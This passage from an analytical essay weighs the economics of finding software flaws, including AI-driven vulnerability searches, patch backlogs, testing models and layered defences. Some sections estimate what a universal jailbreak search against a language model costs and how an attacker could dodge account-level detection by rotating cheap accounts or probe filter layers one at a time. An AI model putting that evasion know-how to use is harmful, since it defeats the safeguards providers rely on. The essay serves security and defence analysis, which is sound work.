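The $100,000 may also understate the cost of discovery, because it covers only a search that succeeded. Anthropic reports that an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard method for encrypting data, cost about the same, but it doesn't give the cost of searches that found nothing. If each search costs $100,000 and one target in five yields an attack like the one on HAWK, the expected cost per attack is $500,000.

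Checking the answer can be expensive too. The HAWK attack was easy to verify because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key. The AES attack is far too slow to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. At $210,000 a year each, their time was worth about $35,000, a third of the usage bill.

### Who pays for the searcher?

In Go, the attackers trained a program that was useless for anything except beating KataGo, so the cost of the attack includes all of its training. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for hacking, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Most of the model's cost would have been worth paying even if nobody had used it to look for flaws.

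Anthropic hasn't published what the model cost to train, so the next table uses the earlier estimate of $140 million, for a Claude model trained with 10²⁶ operations, as a stand-in. It adds different shares of that sum to the cost of the HAWK search and compares each total with $2 million, the middle estimate of what HAWK cost to build.

| What the attacker's cost includes | Total | Share of $2 million |
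|---|---|---|
| Usage bill only | $100,000 | 5% |
| Usage, with training shared over $5 billion of use | $102,800 | 5.1% |
| Usage, with training shared over $100 million of use | $240,000 | 12% |
| Usage and the whole training run | $140.1 million | 7,005% |

The first two rows are almost the same, so for a popular model the usage bill is a good measure of what a search costs. The bill may even be slightly too high, because part of the price normally goes towards paying for training. The last row is for an attacker that can't buy access, such as a government that no AI company will serve, and must build an equivalent model alone. For that attacker, breaking HAWK would have cost 70 times as much as creating it. If the research behind the final training run is included, the multiple could be several hundred.

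But the attacker in the last row could use the same model to search thousands of other targets. If each search costs $20,000, spreading the $140 million over 7,000 searches only doubles the cost of each.

### Could a cheaper model find the same flaws?

An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would remove both the training cost and the developer's power to refuse customers. Epoch AI reports that the security startup AISLE claims even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

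Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it. A model searching a whole operating system must also pass over thousands of harmless pieces of code without raising too many false alarms. A fair test would give an open model the same program and budget, with no hint about where to look, but Epoch AI's review cites no such test. The AI Cyber Challenge doesn't settle the question either, since two teams adapted open models for it and only one used them in the final, because commercial models were less risky.

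A weaker model can find a flaw for less money than a stronger one, even if it succeeds less often per run. If a run costs c and finds the flaw with probability p, the expected cost of finding it is c/p. A model that costs a fiftieth as much per run and succeeds a tenth as often therefore finds the flaw for a fifth of the price. This works only if the weaker model has some chance of finding the flaw and checking its reports is cheap. Software can automatically check reports of flaws that crash a program. But a person usually has to check reports of mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets in the wrong people, and checking false alarms could cost more than the weaker model saves.

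Open models can probably find some of the same flaws as Mythos Preview for less money, but the public evidence doesn't show how many. They are less likely to match it at turning flaws into exploits, where its lead over other models was clearest.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

A software maker can run the same search as an attacker, and can do so before release, when nobody outside has the code. The maker also doesn't need a working exploit, only enough evidence to fix the flaw. Carlini and colleagues expect AI-assisted searching to favour defenders eventually, as fuzzing did, but think attackers could have the advantage during the transition.

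Companies that search their own code with AI have found thousands of flaws so far. About 50 organisations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Business customers of a separate Anthropic product used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

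Progress has been much slower for open-source software, because volunteers maintain a lot of it. Anthropic has been scanning open-source projects itself and keeps a public tally. Openwall (2026) preserves the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
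| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that patching rate, clearing the existing reports would take nearly four years even if no more arrived. The reports cover only some of the 37,966 candidate flaws the models have found. Outside security firms have reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those as real.

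These numbers probably overstate the backlog. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may not notice. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some will be false alarms. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94.2% also includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers don't think are worth fixing. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check its data.

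Anthropic says flaws remain unpatched because people can't keep up. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, already dealing with a flood of worthless AI-written bug reports, have asked the company to slow down. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Divided equally among the 4,458 unpatched flaws, that would be about $7,900 each, far more than most probably cost to find.

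A patch also creates a risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw was, so they no longer have to pay to find it. The two Linux exploits suggest that a model can then write an exploit for a couple of thousand dollars. That work used to take a skilled person days or weeks, which gave users some time to install the update.

### Bounties and prices in 2026

If a search costs $500 per flaw and the average reward is $7,900, outsiders have a strong reason to search and makers have a strong reason to find the flaws first. Microsoft's $20 million in bounties for the year to June 2026 would pay for a thousand searches the size of the one on OpenBSD. So far, the effect visible in the published figures is a rise in the number of reports. Microsoft's total payments also rose, but the total doesn't show whether the reward for a given kind of flaw has changed.

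There is even less evidence on whether AI has changed the prices brokers pay. Crowdfense's early-2026 offer for a Chrome chain predates Mythos Preview, and few people outside Project Glasswing could use the model when it came out. In principle, AI could lower prices by letting more people build such chains, or raise them if software makers use it to remove so many flaws that working chains become scarce.

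AI could also lower the value of the exploits that governments and brokers already hold. AI searchers may be finding many of the same flaws, which software makers can then fix. VulnCheck noticed that maintainers had apparently fixed several of the flaws on Anthropic's list before Anthropic reported them. One was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE had found that flaw and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report.

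The exploits in the private collection that Ablon and Bogart studied lasted 6.9 years on average. If AI raised the risk of losing an exploit to 50% a year, the average life would fall to two years. An exploit worth the same amount each year it works would then lose about 70% of its value, even if it cost just as much to find.

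## Why can one flaw be cheap to find when removing them all is expensive?

Software makers and attackers can now run the same AI searches for flaws, but an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a maker has to fix every flaw an attacker might find. The security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), used an invented example to show how much more work the maker can face.

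### A thousand hours against ten million

Suppose a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and a tester runs into any particular bug about once in a billion hours. An attacker with a day job tests for 1,000 hours a year. The defender has the source code, dozens of experts and help from allied governments, and can test for 10 million hours a year.

A million bugs that each appear once in a billion hours together cause one failure every thousand hours. An attacker who tests for a thousand hours a year therefore finds about one bug a year. A defender who does 10,000 times as much testing finds about 10,000 bugs, which is 1% of the total, so there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance, but those figures would need 100 million hours of testing.)

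Removing every bug would take far longer, because testers can't target the remaining bugs. When half the bugs are gone, finding the next one takes 2,000 hours on average instead of 1,000, and finding the last takes a billion. The total for all million bugs is about 14.4 billion hours. At $100 an hour, finding the first bug costs the attacker $100,000, while removing them all costs $1.4 trillion.

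Anderson argues that if only 1% of the bugs matter for security, the attacker would need 100 helpers or would have to trade information with other attackers, but that this would still take far less effort than an effective defence.

The attacker in Anderson's example can find a bug quickly because the defender has covered so little of the product, and enough further testing would make the attack much harder. After D billion hours of testing, a fraction e^(−D) of the bugs remains, so the attacker needs about 1,000·e^D hours to find one. The elasticity of the attacker's hours with respect to the defender's testing is therefore D. After the first year D is 0.01, and doubling the testing raises the attacker's hours by about 1%. At 5 billion hours, doubling the testing raises them 148-fold, from about 148,000 to 22 million.

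KataGo fits the example fairly well, since a deliberate search found an exploit that had not come up in far more training games. The jailbreak results fit less well. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5, a difference that would be surprising if developers removed flaws one at a time.

Anderson mentions that one change can remove many flaws at once, which may explain the difference. If half of the security-critical bugs are stack overflows, a common kind of memory error, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into runnable software) might remove all of them. A filter that checks every answer could similarly stop many jailbreaks at once.

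### Why the last bugs take the longest

Anderson's example treats all bugs as equally hard to find, but real bugs vary enormously in difficulty. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) worked out that, because of this variation, the chance that the next test of a large system fails falls only as k/t, where t is the amount of testing so far and k is a constant.

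A bug that appears ε times per hour has a probability of e^(−εt) of surviving t hours of testing, so on average it adds ε·e^(−εt) to the failure rate. Frequent bugs add almost nothing because testers have nearly always removed them by then, and very rare bugs add almost nothing because they hardly ever appear. The largest contribution comes from bugs with ε = 1/t, so after 1,000 hours of testing, most failures come from bugs that appear about once in 1,000 hours.

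Now suppose the program has about as many bugs that appear once in 100 hours as once in 1,000 or once in 10,000. In mathematical terms, the density of bugs at rate ε is k/ε. Adding up their contributions gives

∫ ε · (k/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = k/t

The table shows this calculation for an invented program with 70 bugs. Ten appear about once in 10 hours, ten about once in 100 hours, and so on up to once in 10 million hours.

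| Hours of testing so far | Bugs removed | Average hours until the next failure | Hours of testing per bug since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 21 | |
| 1,000 | 27 | 213 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 37 | 2,130 | 900 |
| 100,000 | 47 | 21,300 | 9,000 |

Each tenfold increase in testing removes ten more bugs and makes failures ten times rarer. Brady and colleagues report that IBM's records for its mainframe operating systems show the same pattern, with a failure rate of k/t after t hours of testing, where k is a constant. They also cite a common rule that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing before anyone can expect it to run 10,000 hours without failing.

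If an attacker searches the same way the testers do, this law gives an elasticity of exactly 1. Doubling the testing doubles the cost of finding the next flaw, so the ratio of the two stays the same however much the defender spends. The elasticity of iPhone exploit prices with respect to Apple's research budget is close to this, at roughly 1.1.

The k/t law describes the failures that the testers themselves would see, but attackers don't usually search in the same way as the testers. Brady and colleagues note that a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, but another tester given the same program often finds important bugs quite quickly. They also prove what they call a version of Murphy's law, that debugging removes the smallest number of bugs that will let a program pass its tests.

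Adversarial training seems to teach a system to resist the attacks it trains on, but not reliably other versions of them. This happened with KataGo and with the language models that Howe and colleagues defended.

The language models also did worse than the k/t law predicts, since the slopes for attack compute against defence compute were below 1. One likely reason is that the law assumes each repair removes a bug and adds none, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in cases unrelated to the attack. Even the simple rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early created a new weakness.

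### Are flaws scarce or plentiful?

Rescorla's objection to rewards for finding flaws holds only if flaws are so plentiful that repairs barely reduce the supply. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Rescorla used a public database of reported flaws to look for signs that the supply was shrinking.

In four systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, Rescorla found no clear decline in the rate at which people discovered flaws after release. When he grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in a product, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Combining all the data gave a half-life of about 2.5 years, but this exaggerates the decline because recently released programs had not existed long enough for anyone to find old flaws in them.

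If the supply isn't shrinking, reporting a flaw may do more harm than good, because the patch gives the flaw away to attackers. By Rescorla's reckoning, disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

p · (C_private + C_public) > C_public

Here p is the chance that a criminal would otherwise find the flaw, C_private is the damage done while only a few attackers know about it, and C_public is the damage done once everyone knows. If the private damage is $1 million and the public damage is $4 million, disclosure is worthwhile only when p is above 80%. If flaws are so plentiful that two people rarely find the same one, p is close to zero.

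Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), concluded instead that the supply of older flaws in OpenBSD was shrinking. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long prioritized security, and they traced each flaw through the history of the source code to when it first appeared. Of 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years, 87 were already in the version from May 1998. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. By their estimate, the average wait for the next report rose from about 20 days to about 42, and searchers had found about two-thirds of the original flaws.

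If people searched equally hard throughout, the next flaw took about twice as much effort to find at the end as at the beginning. But neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, later found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Fixes can therefore drop because fewer people are working on them, even if there are as many flaws as before.

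The decline in OpenBSD's flaw discovery rate did not fit an exponential curve, as it should have if all flaws were equally hard to find. Of the seven models Ozment and Schechter tried, only a logarithmic one gave acceptable results. In that model, the discovery rate eventually falls as 1/t, as it does in the model of Brady and colleagues. Searchers would then never reach a last flaw, so the estimate that they had found two-thirds of the flaws is rough at best.

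Later evidence mostly supports Ozment and Schechter. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. They concluded that both had become more secure, although newer code was not necessarily safer. The number of flaws left in old, unchanged code does seem to fall slowly, while new code adds more.

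How scarce flaws are also depends on who is looking. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that human reviewers had missed. The flaw dates from about when Ozment and Schechter's data begins. Scarcity hardly matters for an organisation that is slow to install updates, because attackers can use flaws that are already public. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that there are already more flaws available than attackers have the capacity to exploit.

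Bug bounty programmes show diminishing returns more directly. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of launch and then fell roughly as 1/t^0.4. At that rate, a programme in its hundredth week receives 16% as many valid reports as in its first week, whereas a k/t law would give 1%. Maillart and colleagues suggest the slower decline may come from how people schedule their work. Changes to the products could also sustain the flow of reports.

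In their model, each researcher's chance of finding another bug is a fixed fraction of the chance of finding the previous one. If the fraction is 0.8, the researcher finds four more bugs on average after the first. Later bugs earn higher rewards, but not enough to offset the lower chance of finding them, so researchers move on to newly launched programmes.

The decline in reports is therefore a poor measure of how many flaws are left. Maillart and colleagues found that the number of bugs discovered grew faster than the number of researchers, which suggests that each researcher runs out of ideas while many flaws remain. A similar effect may explain why AISI's experts could break GPT-5.5 when FAR.AI's prepared candidates could not.

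### Attack first, defence later

Whether flaws are scarce also affects who gains when both sides search harder. In the simplest model that Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, consider, a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is

S = A · (N − D)/N

with A and D no larger than N. The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody adds new ones, and that each unit of effort finds one flaw until there are none left. The table applies it to a system with 100 flaws.

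| Defender's effort | Zero-days for an attacker who makes the same effort | Effort an attacker needs for one zero-day | That effort as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 101% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 50 | 25 | 2 | 4% |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 11% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 100 | 101% |

If both sides increase their effort by the same proportion, the attacker benefits while the defender has found fewer than half the flaws, because the defender misses most of the flaws the attacker finds. Past the halfway point, the defender finds most of them and benefits instead. When the defender has found D of N flaws, a 1% increase in the defender's effort raises the attacker's cost by about D/(N − D) percent, which exceeds 1% once D passes N/2.

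The dispute over scarcity matters because it affects which side gains when both search more. More searching would favour OpenBSD's defenders if people really had found two-thirds of its original flaws, but it would favour the attackers if Rescorla was right about Windows NT.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. The defender must be able to stop attacks at any weak point it fully covers, and must be able to cover every weak point with enough investment. At lower levels of investment, the attacker must be able to find gaps. The attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point.

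Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition about covering every weak point. Suppose each defensive missile has an 80% chance of stopping the attacking missile it is aimed at. If each side fires ten, two attacking missiles get through on average, and if each side fires a hundred, twenty do. The defender can't fire enough missiles to form a wall, because they would interfere with each other.

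Go programs and language models look more like missile defence than ordinary software in this respect. A patch usually closes a software flaw for good, but retraining KataGo closed only particular forms of the cyclic exploit, and there are far too many possible positions to train on them all. A defender could still cover them if the network learned a general principle. Howe and colleagues' suggestion that defence could win at larger model sizes depends on something like this.

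Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the basic pattern holds even with diminishing returns, and that overlap between the flaws the two sides find helps the defender. AI could increase this overlap if both sides search with the same model.

New flaws make the defender's job harder. If five flaws are found each week and each stays open for ten weeks, about 50 are open at any time. If AI quadruples the number found each week, about 200 will be open, unless repairs also become four times faster. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this process in more detail and finds that the number of open flaws rises substantially when AI speeds up only the attackers.

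Equal growth on both sides is far from certain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, defenders in critical sectors have difficulty adopting AI tools because there are no standard quality checks for them, a constraint attackers don't face. Finding flaws also helps defenders only if they can fix them, and open-source maintainers have fallen behind on fixes. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automation would decisively favour defence in the long run if defenders could find the large majority of flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

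### Proving that a flaw isn't there

Testing can't show that a program has no bugs left, but *formal verification* can rule out whole kinds of bug by proving mathematically that the program meets a precise specification, with a computer checking each step. If the proof excludes a certain kind of flaw, an attacker can't find one, however much they spend. This is the strongest reason to think some exploits could become extremely expensive.

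Proving software correct can take a lot of work. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, after around 20 person-years. At the same effort per line, a proof for the 35 million lines of Windows 2000 would take about 80,000 person-years.

Anderson proposes making the security-critical part of a system small enough for people to find all its bugs. Engineers understood this by the early 1970s, but Anderson thought they were unlikely to do it soon, for commercial reasons. A company that sells an operating system wants other companies to write programs for it, and strict security makes those programs harder to write.

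Verification also covers only what the specification mentions, and it relies on assumptions about things like the hardware. It is hard to apply to language models because nobody can specify precisely which answers would help someone build a chemical weapon. It is easier to specify what KataGo should do because Go has exact rules, but nobody knows how to prove that a neural network of that size will always judge a ring of stones correctly.

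### When layers multiply the cost

Several imperfect defences can be much stronger than one. Suppose a system has three layers, and a randomly chosen attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past each. If the layers are independent and the attacker learns only whether the whole attempt worked, the chance of success is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

With three layers, the attacker needs a million attempts on average. A fourth layer raises that to 100 million. If every layer costs the defender the same amount, the fourth increases the defender's spending by a third and multiplies the attacker's cost by 100, so the elasticity of the attacker's cost with respect to the defender's spending is about 16.

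This advantage disappears if the attacker can work on one layer at a time. Getting past the first layer takes 100 attempts on average. The attacker can then keep what worked and make about 100 more attempts on each of the other two, for a total of about 300 instead of a million.

Layers of defense add less protection when they share a weakness. Suppose an attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past the first of three layers and, if it does, an even chance of getting past each of the other two. Its chance of getting past all three is then 1/100 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 400.

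| Layers | Attempts with three layers | Attempts with four layers | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, and the attacker learns only the final result | 1 million | 100 million | 16 |
| Independent, but the attacker can test each separately | 300 | 400 | 1 |
| Correlated, and the attacker learns only the final result | 400 | 800 | 2.4 |

Exploit chains for phones belong mostly in the middle row. An attacker can buy an iPhone and study its defences separately, so the labour of finding each flaw in the chain adds to the total instead of multiplying it. Layers of defence still help, partly by shortening the time each chain keeps working.

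KataGo's search and network are an example of correlated layers. The search should catch the network's mistakes, but it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so both tend to evaluate a ring of stones incorrectly. That helps explain why even very long searches did not stop the cyclic exploit.

The filters around a language model could come closer to the top row, because the company decides what a user sees. It can make a refusal look the same whichever layer caused it, which gives an attacker less information. But filters trained on examples written by the company's own models, as Anthropic's were, could miss the same attacks as the model they protect. Outsiders can't tell from the published results how independent the layers are.

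### Making each failure expensive

Detection raises the cost of a search even if it doesn't make any single attempt less likely to succeed. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and has a probability d of triggering a penalty F, the expected cost of a success is

(c + d·F)/p

Suppose an attempt costs $1 and succeeds once in a thousand times. Without detection, a success costs $1,000 on average. If the company closes the attacker's account after one attempt in a hundred, and each replacement costs $500, the average rises to $6,000.

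By the earlier calculation, finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the chemical domain takes about 1,460 requests. If SpaceXAI detected one such request in a thousand, an attacker would have a 23% chance of sending them all without getting caught. If it detected one in a hundred, the chance would be about one in 2.4 million.

An attacker who can easily open new accounts would get around this for about $300. With an average of 100 requests per account, the search would need about 15 accounts at $20 each. That is about three times the API fees but still affordable for almost anyone. Detection becomes a serious obstacle only if new identities are expensive, the company can link accounts to the same person, or getting caught leads to arrest.

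It also works only when attackers have to search for flaws on the defender's own system. Someone who has downloaded KataGo, bought an iPhone or copied an open-source program can try any number of attacks in private.
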